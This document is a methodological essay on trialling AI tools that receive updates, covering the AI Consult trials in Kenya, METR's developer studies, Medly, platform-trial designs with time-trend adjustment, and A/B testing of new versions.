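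Pinning the model did not keep other conditions constant. The study took place in the dry season, when only 2.6% of patients had malaria, so the same snapshot might perform differently a few months later. Until 25 February, a fault in the records software also made doctors always rate the unassisted plan first. The team discarded the ratings from those weeks, leaving ratings for 491 patients, but kept all 660 patients for the comparisons with laboratory tests.

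On 28 April 2025, while the clinics were still enrolling patients, OpenAI announced that it would shut down o1-mini, the model being tested, on 27 October. Data collection ended on 17 October, according to the registry. The paper came out in January 2026, more than two months after the model was shut down.

### Revising the tool first and freezing it afterwards

Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that checks a patient's record as the clinician fills it in. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem and a yellow bell for moderate concerns. Serious concerns trigger a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

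In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied the release of an AI decision support tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. The paper reports 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579. Penda and OpenAI ran the study together, and OpenAI funded it.

Penda kept revising the tool throughout February, which it called the induction period. It rewrote prompts that produced too many alerts, such as requests for tests the clinics could not perform. Staff who watched clinicians at work found that replies arrived too late to be useful, so engineers reworked the code until the average reply took less than three seconds. The main analysis covers only visits from 1 March onward. Penda also began coaching clinicians on that date and telling them how they ranked against colleagues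 at resolving red alerts.

A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table gives the percentage reduction in errors among clinicians who had it, with 95% intervals.

| Type of error | Induction period (tool still changing) | Main period |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
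| Choice of tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

Coaching may well work, as Korom and colleagues conclude from the larger effects in the main period, but by then the tool had also improved and the clinicians had a month's more practice. The comparison cannot separate these causes. The differences between the periods are also uncertain. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that, if the tool's true effect had stayed the same, chance would produce gaps as large as those observed about 4% of the time for history-taking, 7% for treatment and 18% for diagnosis.

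Penda also ran AI Consult silently for the clinicians who did not have it, recording the alerts they would have seen. This let Penda distinguish changes in the clinicians from changes in the tool. The share of visits whose first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, but stayed between 45% and 50% among those without it. If Penda had made the tool more lenient, the share would have fallen in both groups. Instead, the clinicians with access had learned to avoid the mistakes that set off alerts, and pinning the tool's version would not have prevented that learning.

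A team can plan this sequence from the start. It spends a first period fixing problems that real use exposes, freezes the system on a date announced in advance, and bases its main result on what happens afterwards. Ideally, the people who join the trial after the freeze have never used the earlier versions. Penda's clinicians had used them, so the main-period result includes the effect of whatever they learned in February.

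### A fixed prompt and an uncertain model

Four days after that study ended, a second trial of AI Consult began at Penda's clinics. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, the clinicians who provide most primary care in Kenya, to work with the tool (52) or without it (51). Between 22 April and 16 July 2025, they saw 9,691 enrolled patients at 16 clinics.

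The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Family physicians judged each case without knowing which officers had the tool.

According to the methods section, the team used a temperature of 0.1, a cap on reply length and a version-controlled prompt with fixed instructions, which it has published. The prompt and settings were probably the same throughout, although version control only records edits and does not prevent them.

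Which version of the model the trial used is less certain. Agweyu and colleagues describe it as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but the trial began in April 2025, so a May release could not have served the first patients. OpenAI's retirement lists include general-purpose GPT-4o snapshots from May, August and November 2024 but none from 2025. Perhaps "May 2025" is a mistake for May 2024, or perhaps the model changed during the first weeks of the trial. The full dated identifier would have shown which version was used.

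Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. The raw odds of failure were 8% higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds in the main analysis were 23% lower (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because the interval includes 1, the trial did not establish a difference in either direction.

The raw and adjusted figures can disagree because the two groups drew their patients from the clinics in different proportions. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of the controls, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the AI group and 13% of the controls. If patients at some clinics do worse regardless of who treats them, the group with a larger share of its patients there will have more failures overall. A hypothetical example with two clinics shows how this could reverse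 the result.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic X | 192 failures in 6,000 patients (3.2%) | 120 in 3,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic Y | 32 in 4,000 (0.8%) | 70 in 7,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 224 in 10,000 (2.2%) | 190 in 10,000 (1.9%) |

The tool cuts failures by a fifth at each clinic but appears to increase them overall, because most of its patients attend clinic X, where failures are common. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. An adjusted analysis relies mainly on comparisons within clinics and, in this example, gives an odds ratio of about 0.8. Agweyu and colleagues used a model that also allows for differences between individual officers, so that a few busy ones with unusual outcomes don't dominate the result.

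The adjusted figure is the better estimate, since randomising only 103 officers can easily leave the groups unevenly spread across clinics. But it depends on a statistical model and on 196 failures, an average of 12 per clinic. The paper reports that the estimate favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, which makes this agreement weaker evidence. The trial was designed to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit.

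As in Nigeria, experts who read the notes saw clearer benefits. The odds that they judged a treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher with the tool. The 13% cut in treatment errors in the earlier Kenyan study describes what clinicians wrote down, while this trial's inconclusive result describes what happened to patients, so comparing the two doesn't show that AI Consult got worse. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* quotes a co-author, Alastair Denniston, who points out that many conditions in primary care get better by themselves, so better reasoning may change outcomes only slightly.

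The earlier study may also have affected the later one. Penda employs just over a hundred clinical officers, and 57 clinicians had used AI Consult until 18 April. If the new random allocation ignored the old one, about half of the new control group would have had weeks of practice with the tool. Anything they had learned from it would make the tool look less useful.

### When the tested version is out of date

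Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer models to do better. Their last patient enrolled in July 2025, and the journal accepted the paper in June 2026. If the trial used the May 2024 snapshot, which OpenAI scheduled to shut down on 23 October 2026, clinics had less than five months after the paper's acceptance to buy the tested model.

Freezing suits decisions about a version that will stay available, such as a model that a hospital runs on its own computers. If a tool depends on a commercial model, the tested version may no longer be available when the results arrive, leaving a choice between its successor and no tool at all. The results are then evidence about the successor only if we assume that it works at least as well for the same people, which a frozen trial cannot test.

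A long freeze also affects participants. If a clearly better version comes out halfway through, it becomes harder to justify keeping the treatment group on the worse one. Some participants may start using the better version on their own, and the trial then no longer tests a single version. A shorter trial reduces all of these problems, although it usually has fewer participants or a shorter follow-up.

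### Short trials, repeated

Harrison and colleagues propose running small trials quickly and repeating them as the product changes. Their four-week evaluation of the Medly tutoring platform consisted of 39 small trials, each run by a teacher. Software checked the data and produced a report for each class, so teachers did not have to do the statistics. Medly paid for the evaluation.

Among the 644 pupils who finished, the gain from Medly was 0.33 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.48. The estimates were 0.31 in physics, 0.32 in chemistry and 0.52 in biology, but the differences between subjects could easily be due to chance.

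The main weakness is that 33% of the control group and 28% of the Medly group dropped out. The average gain of 2.56 marks out of 35 would disappear only if the Medly pupils who left would have scored roughly 6 marks lower than the controls who left. That gap would be large, but it remains possible because nobody knows why these pupils dropped out.

Harrison and colleagues describe three stages. An initial trial gives a provisional result, further trials test whether it recurs with other pupils or a newer version, and the accumulated results show how much the effect varies and why. They see this approach as a complement to large trials. It depends on every trial using the same protocol, measuring the same core outcomes and recording which version was used.

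The outcome measure has to stay the same too. In the Medly trial, an AI system marked the tests and teachers checked the marks. If a repeat used a newer marking system that was more generous to well-structured answers, Medly's effect could appear to grow without any change in the tutoring. The measured effect also depends on what the control pupils use. Some revised with other digital products, such as Sparx Science and BBC Bitesize. If those improved by the next trial, Medly's measured effect would shrink.

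Small trials are much better at detecting whether a tool works than whether an update improved it. The Medly estimate is accurate to about 0.15 standard deviations either way. The difference between two such estimates is accurate only to about 0.21, because both contribute error. Two trials of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting an update's improvement only if it added about 0.3 standard deviations, almost doubling Medly's effect. Detecting an improvement of 0.1 would take about 5,900 finishers in each trial.

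### Meta-regression on version

Pooling many trials can provide that precision. A meta-analysis averages the results of several trials, giving more weight to the more precise ones. A meta-regression also asks whether the results vary with some feature of the trials, which here would be the version they tested. For trial j, the simplest model is

estimateⱼ = b₀ + b₁xⱼ + uⱼ + eⱼ

where xⱼ is 0 if the trial tested version A and 1 if it tested version B. The average effect of version A is b₀, and b₁ is how much larger the effect is in trials of version B. The term eⱼ is the chance error from having a limited number of participants, with a standard error sⱼ that each trial reports. The term uⱼ covers everything else that makes one trial's true effect differ from another's, such as the schools or the teachers, and its typical size is τ. Each trial receives a weight of 1/(sⱼ² + τ²).

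Suppose two trials of version A find effects of 0.30 and 0.36, and two of version B find 0.45 and 0.51, each with a standard error of 0.08. The averages are 0.33 and 0.48, so b₁ is 0.15. If trials differ only by chance and version (τ = 0), the 95% interval for b₁ runs from about −0.01 to 0.31. If other differences between trials typically shift the effect by 0.10 (τ = 0.10), the interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.40.

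Enrolling more pupils in each trial reduces sⱼ but not τ, so a few very large trials can still leave b₁ uncertain. Running more trials of each version reduces the error from both sources. With only one trial per version, no analysis can separate b₁ from uⱼ, because any difference between the results could come from the update or from something else that differed between the trials.

Even with many trials, b₁ is not a randomised comparison, because nobody assigned versions to trials at random. Randomisation within each trial protects only that trial's estimate. If all the trials of version A took place in autumn and all those of version B just before the exams, b₁ would include the effect of approaching exams. Adding a term for the date cannot solve this if every trial after a certain day used version B. Running some trials of A alongside trials of B helps.

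### Why METR's two trials cannot be subtracted

Two experiments by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, show how much can change between one trial and the next. For both, METR recruited experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for each task, and the developers recorded how long each task took. METR did not fix the AI version in either trial, and the second was meant to test the latest tools.

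In the first trial, between February and June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer. The second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, who contributed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new recruits (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

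These results don't give a sound estimate of how much the tool updates reduced task time, because the developers, their tasks and the way they worked changed along with the tools. Dividing the later multiplier for task time with AI (0.82) by the earlier one (1.19) gives 0.69, an apparent cut of 31%. Using the new recruits' figure of 0.96 instead of 0.82 gives an apparent cut of 19%.

Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks so they would not risk having to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

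Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so the total falls from 100 hours to 75, a saving of 25%. If the developer withholds three of the tasks that AI speeds up from the trial, the other seven take 70 hours without AI and 60 with it, and the measured saving falls to 14%. Better tools give developers more reason to withhold tasks, so this bias can hide the improvement that a repeated trial is meant to detect.

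An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports this account. It estimates that AI reduced task time by 6% across the second trial, and by 12% on tasks that developers had predicted, before random assignment, would be much quicker with AI. Developers were inclined to withhold tasks of this kind.

If developers withhold tasks before randomisation, the comparison on the remaining tasks is still fair, but the result applies to a narrower set of work. Abandoning tasks after learning that AI is forbidden is a more serious problem, because the two groups of completed tasks are no longer alike. METR found that some developers were less likely to finish tasks in the no-AI condition, and one finished none of them. If they tended to give up on the longest tasks, the average time without AI would be too low and AI would look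 less helpful than it was.

Task times had also become harder to record, because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent ran. The no-AI condition may have changed too. One developer compared going back to working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. If people who rely on AI become slower without it, the measured benefit of AI will rise even if the tools stay the same.

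METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. It thinks the second trial's estimates are probably too low because of the withheld tasks and the refusals.

It is considering several other designs, each with drawbacks. Shorter, better-paid experiments might persuade more people to accept the no-AI condition. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, and reusing those tasks would make successive trials easier to compare, but they may not resemble developers' normal work. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would give them less reason to withhold particular tasks, but it would probably drive away more of the people who refuse to give up AI, and it would need more participants for the same precision.

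If the old tools are still available, a trial could instead randomly assign developers to the old or new ones. Nobody would have to work without AI, and both groups would work in the same months under the same rules.

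## Adding new versions to a running trial

A running trial can compare old and new versions of the system by adding a randomised group for each new version. Medical researchers call this design a platform trial and each group an arm. They use it to test a series of treatments without setting up a new trial for each one.

### How a version joins the trial

A platform trial has one master protocol, a document that sets out who can take part, which outcomes to measure and when an arm may open or close. The arms often share a control group, which reduces the total number of participants. *Adaptive platform trials* (Ferreyro, Patino and Ferreira, 2026) notes that an AI decision support tool can be one of the arms, but gives no example.

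For a tool that receives updates, the trial would open with version A and a control group that doesn't have the tool. When the provider releases version B, the team pins it and adds it as a third arm. From that day, each new participant has an equal chance of being assigned to the control group, A or B, while people who enrolled earlier stay in their original group. The team keeps enrolling people in A alongside B for a period set in the protocol, then closes A to new participants. It later adds version C in the same way, with B as the old version.

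Closing A on the day B opens would fill B's arm sooner, but the trial would lose its only direct measurement of the update effect. In the running example, suppose A stays open in period 2 and each open arm enrols 500 people per period.

| Error rate | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 20% | 16% |
| Version A | 18% | 14% |
| Version B | Not yet open | 10% |

The update effect is now 14 − 10 = 4 points, with no assumption about A.

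### Old controls make a new version look better

By the end of period 2 the trial has 1,000 controls. For version B, the 500 from period 2 are concurrent and the 500 from period 1 are non-concurrent. The pooled controls have an error rate of 18%, so B appears to prevent 8 errors per hundred tasks. It prevents 6 when compared with the concurrent controls alone. The other 2 come from the time trend, because half of the pooled controls did their tasks when the error rate was 4 points higher.

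The bias grows with the share of old controls. If 80% of them came from period 1, their average error rate would be 19.2% and B would appear to prevent 9.2 errors. Even with half from period 1, a version with no effect would seem to work, since its users would make errors 16% of the time and the pooled controls 18%. In *Statistical Modeling to Adjust for Time Trends in Adaptive Platform Trials*, Krotka, Posch and colleagues (2025) simulated trials with ten treatment arms and found that pooling all the controls produced too many false positives when outcomes improved over time. The problem worsened as the number of old controls grew.

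Using only concurrent controls removes this bias as long as the allocation ratio stays the same. Suppose B has no effect and stays open for two periods, with background error rates of 16% and then 12%. The team assigns 100 people to B and 100 to control in the first of these periods, then 300 to B and 100 to control in the second. B's users average 13% errors and the controls 14%, so B appears to prevent one error per hundred tasks. All the controls are concurrent, but three quarters of B's users enrolled in the second period, when errors were rarer, compared with half of the controls. In their 2026 paper on time trends, Bofill Roig and colleagues avoid this bias by comparing the arms within each period and then averaging the differences.

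### Using earlier controls through regression

Leaving out the earlier controls discards data that the team has paid for. Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2021), in *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls*, examine a regression that keeps them:

outcome = baseline + version effect + period effect

In the example the baseline is 20%, the error rate among controls in period 1. The version effect is −2 points for A and −6 for B, and the period effect is −4 in period 2. These four numbers reproduce every figure in the table. For instance, A's rate in period 2 is 20 − 2 − 4 = 14%.

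The regression can use the earlier controls because A recruited in both periods. Let C₁ and C₂ be the error rates among controls in the two periods, and A₁ and A₂ the rates among users of version A. The regression then estimates the control error rate in period 2 as

(1 − ρ) × C₂ + ρ × [C₁ + (A₂ − A₁)]

The term in square brackets is the earlier controls' rate plus the change among A's users, which gives 20 + (14 − 18) = 16%. The weight ρ depends on the group sizes and is one quarter here. Both parts of the formula equal 16%, so the estimated effect of B is 6 points, the correct value.

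The gain in precision is modest. The correction adds chance error from three other groups, so the 500 earlier controls add only as much precision as about 167 extra concurrent controls would. This narrows the confidence interval for B's effect by roughly 7%. If A and the control group always enrolled equal numbers, even unlimited data from period 1 could reduce the variance of the estimated control rate by at most half.

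If A had closed when B opened, there would be no A₂ and the earlier controls would add nothing to the estimate. Krotka and colleagues ran simulations with 250 participants in each treatment arm and found that, when the arms did not overlap, the regression had no more power to detect a real effect than the concurrent comparison. Its power was greatest when a new arm opened after every 175 participants, which gave both some overlap and a useful number of earlier controls.

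A team can use data from period 1 without estimating B's effect in that period. Nobody used B then, so an estimate for that period would rest on an assumption that no data could check. Bofill Roig and colleagues (2026) therefore advise defining a treatment's effect over the periods when it was available, even if the analysis also uses data from earlier participants.

### When the time trend differs between arms

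The correction works only if A's users and the controls would have changed by the same amount. This often looks doubtful with an AI tool, because later participants on A may pick up tips from colleagues who have already used it, or trainers may get better at explaining it. If this lowers A's error rate in period 2 to 11% rather than 14%, the regression adjusts the earlier controls' error rate to 20 + (11 − 18) = 13%. The actual error rate among period 2 controls is 16%. The combined estimate is then 0.75 × 16 + 0.25 × 13 = 15.25%, and B's estimated effect shrinks from 6 points to 5.25, although B hasn't changed.

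The error can also be in the opposite direction. If the controls start using a free chatbot, their error rate may fall by 4 points while A's falls by only 1. The same calculation then gives B a benefit of 6.75 points. In general, the bias is ρ times the difference between the two trends, so it is greatest when the regression relies most on earlier controls.

Bofill Roig and colleagues measured the consequences in their 2021 paper with 100,000 simulated trials per scenario. The second treatment had no effect, and the test should have produced a false positive 2.5% of the time. It did so when all groups had the same time trend, even if the trend was gradual rather than a step between periods. In one set of scenarios, the controls improved by a tenth of a standard deviation. If patients on the first treatment improved less than that, the false positive rate could exceed 5% (printed as 0.05%,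 apparently meaning 0.05). If they improved more, the rate could fall below 1%, and the trial became more likely to miss a real benefit. With yes-or-no outcomes and a harmful first treatment, the false positive rate could exceed 10%.

Whether two trends are equal also depends on the scale. In the table, controls and users of A both improved by 4 percentage points, but the odds of an error fell by 24% among controls and 26% among A's users. Logistic regression, the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes, works with odds, so it would treat these as different trends. The discrepancy is small here, but the simulations show that it can inflate false positives when treatment effects are larger.

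Adding a separate term for A in period 2 removes the bias by letting A have its own trend. But A's trend then can't be used to estimate the controls' trend, so the earlier controls no longer contribute to the estimate of B's effect. Testing whether the trends differ offers limited protection, because a trial large enough to measure B's effect may be too small to detect a difference in trends. *On the inclusion of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (2025) shows that ending A's arm early because of its results can add further bias to B's estimate, although a corrected estimator removes much of this added bias.

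For a trial of a changing AI tool, the concurrent comparison is the safer main result. The regression can be reported as a check, and a large disagreement between the two would suggest that the trends differ. Bofill Roig and colleagues view the regression more favourably, especially for small trials, where greater precision may outweigh some bias. They still recommend reporting the concurrent comparison as well.

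Past trials are a poor guide to handling time trends. *Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials* reviewed trials that change their allocation ratios as results come in, and none of those that had finished recruiting accounted for time trends.

### A cancer trial that had to drop its control treatment

I-SPY2, a platform trial of drugs given before surgery for early breast cancer, shows why a team may need earlier controls. It assigns 20% of patients to a shared control group and the rest to experimental treatments. A treatment "graduates" once the data indicate at least an 85% chance that it would beat the control treatment in a hypothetical 300-patient trial. Otherwise, it leaves the trial when it reaches a maximum enrolment. According to *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026), nine of 23 therapies have graduated.

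*Neoadjuvant T-DM1/pertuzumab and paclitaxel/trastuzumab/pertuzumab for HER2+ breast cancer* (Clark, Yau and colleagues, 2021) reports on two treatments that contained the drug pertuzumab. In September 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration approved pertuzumab for use before surgery. The control treatment did not include it, so the investigators and the trial's safety board decided they could no longer assign patients to the control. By then, one of the experimental arms had enrolled only six patients, none of whom had reached surgery.

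The trial had enrolled controls since March 2010, more than three years before the new arms opened. To use these earlier controls, the statisticians built a model they call a "time machine", adapted from one for comparing athletes of different eras. It divides the past into 90-day blocks and uses data from every arm that was open to estimate how response rates changed between blocks. It gives full weight to results from the latest year and less to older ones.

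The model estimated that 56% of patients on one of the pertuzumab treatments had no invasive cancer left at surgery, compared with 25% of controls (the paper's abstract gives 72% and 33%). A time trend alone would have to almost quadruple the odds of this outcome to explain the gap, so the conclusion would probably hold even if the model were somewhat wrong. The treatment graduated and became the new control.

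Clark and colleagues say that enrolment in the old control group ended in early 2014 in one passage and in August 2015 in another, so a reader cannot tell how many of its 31 patients were concurrent controls. An AI trial could avoid this problem by logging the dates when each arm opens and closes. It could also need to replace its control group, as Clark and colleagues did. If people start refusing to work without AI, as many of METR's developers did, an older version of the AI can become the control.

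### Smoothing the time trend

The time machine is a Bayesian method, which means it combines the data with a prior, or what the analyst considers plausible beforehand. Here the prior is that outcomes change gradually, so each block's estimate also uses data from neighbouring blocks, especially when the block has few participants. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* reports that in simulations this gave a smaller mean squared error, which combines bias and chance error, than using only concurrent controls or pooling all controls.

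A method can do well on that measure and still produce too many false positives. Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2024), in *Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls*, varied the prior in simulated trials with three treatments. When the prior allowed for large changes between blocks of 25 participants, false positives generally stayed near 2.5%, but the method had about the same power as the ordinary regression. When the prior assumed changes of about a hundredth of a standard deviation, power increased, but the false positive rate stayed near that level only under weak trends and rose when outcomes were improving strongly. I-SPY2's prior also assumed small changes, with the odds of a response expected to differ by only about 3% between the latest year and the 90 days before it.

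Qian, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Data-Adaptive Integration of Nonconcurrent Data in Platform Trials*, replace blocks with a continuous curve. In one form of their model, the correlation between the true average outcomes of people who enrol at times t and t′ is

exp(−(t − t′)² / 2h²)

where h sets how quickly the past loses its relevance. If h is 4 weeks, the correlation is 0.61 for people who enrolled 4 weeks apart and 0.01 for those 12 weeks apart. The data help to determine h, so the method borrows more when outcomes drift slowly. Qian and colleagues prove that adding earlier controls never increases the model's uncertainty if settings such as h are fixed. They also prove an upper limit on the bias that does not rise when earlier controls enter, but the bias itself can rise within that limit.

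Gradual change is a reasonable assumption for a hospital's mix of patients, but less so for AI trials, because a provider can make an overnight change to a product that the controls use. Krotka and colleagues tested another smooth curve, a spline, under several kinds of trend. The spline kept false positives at the intended rate when the trend was smooth but produced too many when outcomes jumped. The plain regression with period effects kept them at the intended rate in both cases, provided that the trend was the same in every arm.

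Smoothing does not remove the need for all arms to share the same trend, because the time machine, like the regression, uses the other arms to estimate the controls' trend. In the 2024 simulations, both methods failed when one arm had a different trend, and the time machine did even worse when two did. In trials with ten arms whose trends varied randomly around the controls' trend, the differences largely cancelled out and the regression's performance recovered. Versions of one AI tool are less likely to benefit from this cancellation, because if users learn to work with the tool, their results probably improve on every version.

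### Partial pooling across versions

A team can also borrow information about the versions' effects, rather than about the controls. If A and B both helped, a small early result showing that C helps enormously is probably exaggerated. Partial pooling moves each version's estimate towards the average of all the versions:

pooled estimate = w × (the version's own estimate) + (1 − w) × (the average effect)

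w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the version's own estimate, and τ is how much true effects typically differ between versions. A version with few participants has a large s, so its own data get little weight.

Pooling is risky because C may behave unlike its predecessors. Suppose that earlier versions prevented 4 errors per hundred tasks on average, with τ = 2, and that C has a fault that causes 3 extra errors per hundred. Early in the trial of C, the estimate from its arm alone is −3, with a standard error of 3. The weight w is then 4/13, or 0.31, and the pooled estimate is 0.31 × (−3) + 0.69 × 4, or about 1.8, so a harmful version appears to help. Once more data reduce the standard error to 1, w rises to 0.8 and the pooled estimate falls to −1.6, but by then many people have used C.

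With only two or three earlier versions, τ is mostly a guess. One safeguard is to mix the prior with a much vaguer one, which takes over if the new data conflict with the old. Bofill Roig and colleagues tested this safeguard for borrowing control results in 2024 simulations. It reduced the excess of false positives when past and present were very different, but some remained. They also note that methods of this kind cannot gain power while strictly controlling false positives.

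Krotka and colleagues applied partial pooling to the time trends. Their model let each arm depart from the common trend but pulled the departures towards zero. When trends differed, this reduced the excess false positives but did not eliminate them. Partial pooling is therefore most useful for ranking versions or planning the next arm. A decision about whether C is safe should rest on comparing C with its concurrent controls.

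### MARVIN, a chatbot platform without controls

MARVIN began as a chatbot that answers questions from people with HIV about their medication. *Adapting and Evaluating an AI-Based Chatbot Through Patient and Stakeholder Engagement* (Ma, Achiche and colleagues, 2024) sets out a master protocol for extending it to other groups at two Montreal hospital centres. By October 2023 the protocol covered four substudies, with chatbots for people with HIV, for community pharmacists, for breast cancer patients and for the care of children with infections. The chatbots choose from replies that health professionals have approved. Ma and colleagues left out large language models, partly because they can give unverified health information.

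Each chatbot first goes through a three-week usability test with 30 people. During the test, the team updates the chatbot only if it breaks, if new medical information could benefit participants or protect them from harm, or if poor results call for a new version and a repeat test. If the results are good, a 12-month public stage follows, with a target of up to 150 participants. During this stage, the team updates the chatbot regularly and sends users a questionnaire every two months. The team then tests whether average scores exceed fixed thresholds, such as 68 out of 100 for usability and 24 out of 30 for acceptability.

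The protocol describes this as an adaptive platform trial, but it has no control groups. Suppose the average usability score is 66 before an update and 72 after it. The chatbot now passes, but the update may not be the reason. The remaining users have had more practice, and those who disliked the chatbot may have stopped answering the questionnaire. The design cannot separate these explanations, so it cannot estimate the effect of an update. It also cannot show whether people manage their health better with the chatbot than without it.

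People without a chatbot cannot rate how easy it is to use, so the natural control for usability is the previous version. The team could randomly assign half of the users to stay on that version until the next questionnaire. For an outcome such as missed doses, a group with no chatbot would also work. Ma and colleagues chose to study how well the chatbots fit into care and left clinical outcomes to later amendments because researchers have not agreed on how to assess them.

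### When updates arrive faster than arms can fill

Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, recommend designs that draw on platform trials so that results arrive in time. They also warn of "catastrophic confounding" if the definition of an outcome changes midway, as the definition of sepsis did in 2016. Concurrent controls largely prevent this confounding, because a new definition applies to both groups from the same day, but rapid updates are harder to deal with.

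A trial needs about 490 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between B's 10% error rate and the concurrent controls' 16%. If 60 people a week join a trial with three arms, each arm takes about 25 weeks to fill. At the pace of OpenAI's major updates to GPT-4o, a new version would arrive about every ten weeks. An arm that closed after ten weeks would have 200 people and a 43% chance of detecting the same difference. Opening a fourth arm would reduce each arm's intake from 20 people a week to 15.

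The objection is much weaker in a busy service. The second trial of AI Consult in Kenya enrolled about 800 patients a week, and at that rate three arms of 490 would fill in less than two weeks. However, that trial randomised clinicians rather than patients, and its main outcome was much rarer, so it needed far more than 490 people per arm.

A slower trial can skip versions if its protocol opens a new arm only when the previous one is full, and then admits whichever version is current. If C appears while B's arm is still filling, and D is current by the time that arm closes, the trial compares B with D and never tests C. This works only if B stays available long enough to overlap with D. Anthropic's 60-day notice period would cover about a third of a 25-week arm.

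Alternatively, one arm can receive every update as it comes out, while a second keeps version A and a third has no tool. Comparing the first arm with the third estimates the policy effect, and comparing it with the second estimates the combined effect of the updates. This design cannot isolate the effect of any single update, but releases every ten weeks no longer interrupt the trial.

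## Releasing updates at random

A company that runs its own AI product controls who receives each update and when, so it can release updates at random. Software companies call this an A/B test. They randomly divide users between the current version and a new one, run both at the same time and compare the outcomes. Both groups are exposed to the same holidays and rival products, so the difference in their outcomes estimates the update effect.

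The effect of an update is hard to estimate without randomisation. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) compared developers who used AI with colleagues who did not, in the months after three Claude releases. The extra gains for AI users varied in sign, and none was statistically significant. After the last release, Opus 4.6, only 36 developers had even one month without recorded AI use, so almost no comparison group remained. An A/B test of Opus 4.6 against its predecessor would not have needed non-users.

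*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 specialists from online platforms and universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, and a typical one lasts three days to three months.

### Assignment, exposure and rollback

The software usually assigns users by hashing each user's identifier together with a label for the experiment and converting the result into a bucket number. Within an experiment, the same identifier always gives the same bucket, so users keep their version from one visit to the next. In *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents*, Zhang, Bui and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 buckets to test a change to a Google tool that turns written requests into app screens. They gave 100 buckets the change and kept another 100 as controls. Microsoft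 draws a fresh random sample for each experiment when it tests code suggestions, according to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026).

Some companies randomise conversations rather than people. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) reports that most tests of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, work this way because it yields more independent data points. A student may therefore get one version today and another tomorrow. Tests of large changes to Khanmigo's interface randomise users instead.

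An exposure log records when each user first reaches the point where the versions differ. Many assigned users never reach it, which dilutes the measured effect. If only a quarter of assigned users open the tool, an update that prevents 4 errors per hundred tasks among its users prevents 1 per hundred across everyone assigned. Analyzing only exposed users removes this dilution, but the comparison is unbiased only if the version could not have affected who was exposed.

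*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested a sales chatbot called Javo on 100 websites against a second chatbot and against no chatbot. Both chatbots had the same window, greeting and timing, so a visitor's decision to send a first message could not depend on which model would answer. It is therefore reasonable to compare the two chatbots among visitors who sent a message. Visitors in the group without a chatbot could not send a message, so Tannenbaum counted every visitor for that comparison.

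The log also helps check the randomisation. If 2,000 users should divide equally, a split of 1,100 to 900 would almost never occur by chance. A more likely cause is that one version crashes before the log records some of its users. Microsoft found no such sample ratio mismatch in its Copilot tests. Zhang and colleagues found that daily active users, added up over the study, were 1.3% lower in the group with the change. This is harder to interpret, because the change may have driven people away or the groups may have differed from the start. To tell which, they would need user-level assignment and retention logs.

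During the test, the team watches guardrail metrics so that it can stop a bad release early. Khan Academy's include the share of conversations that end in a server error. If one gets worse, the team can roll back the release, returning its users to the old version. Checking repeatedly makes false alarms more likely, so the rule for stopping has to allow for it. Microsoft also delays a release if the results are too uncertain to rule out harm, since a test with too few users can easily miss real harm.

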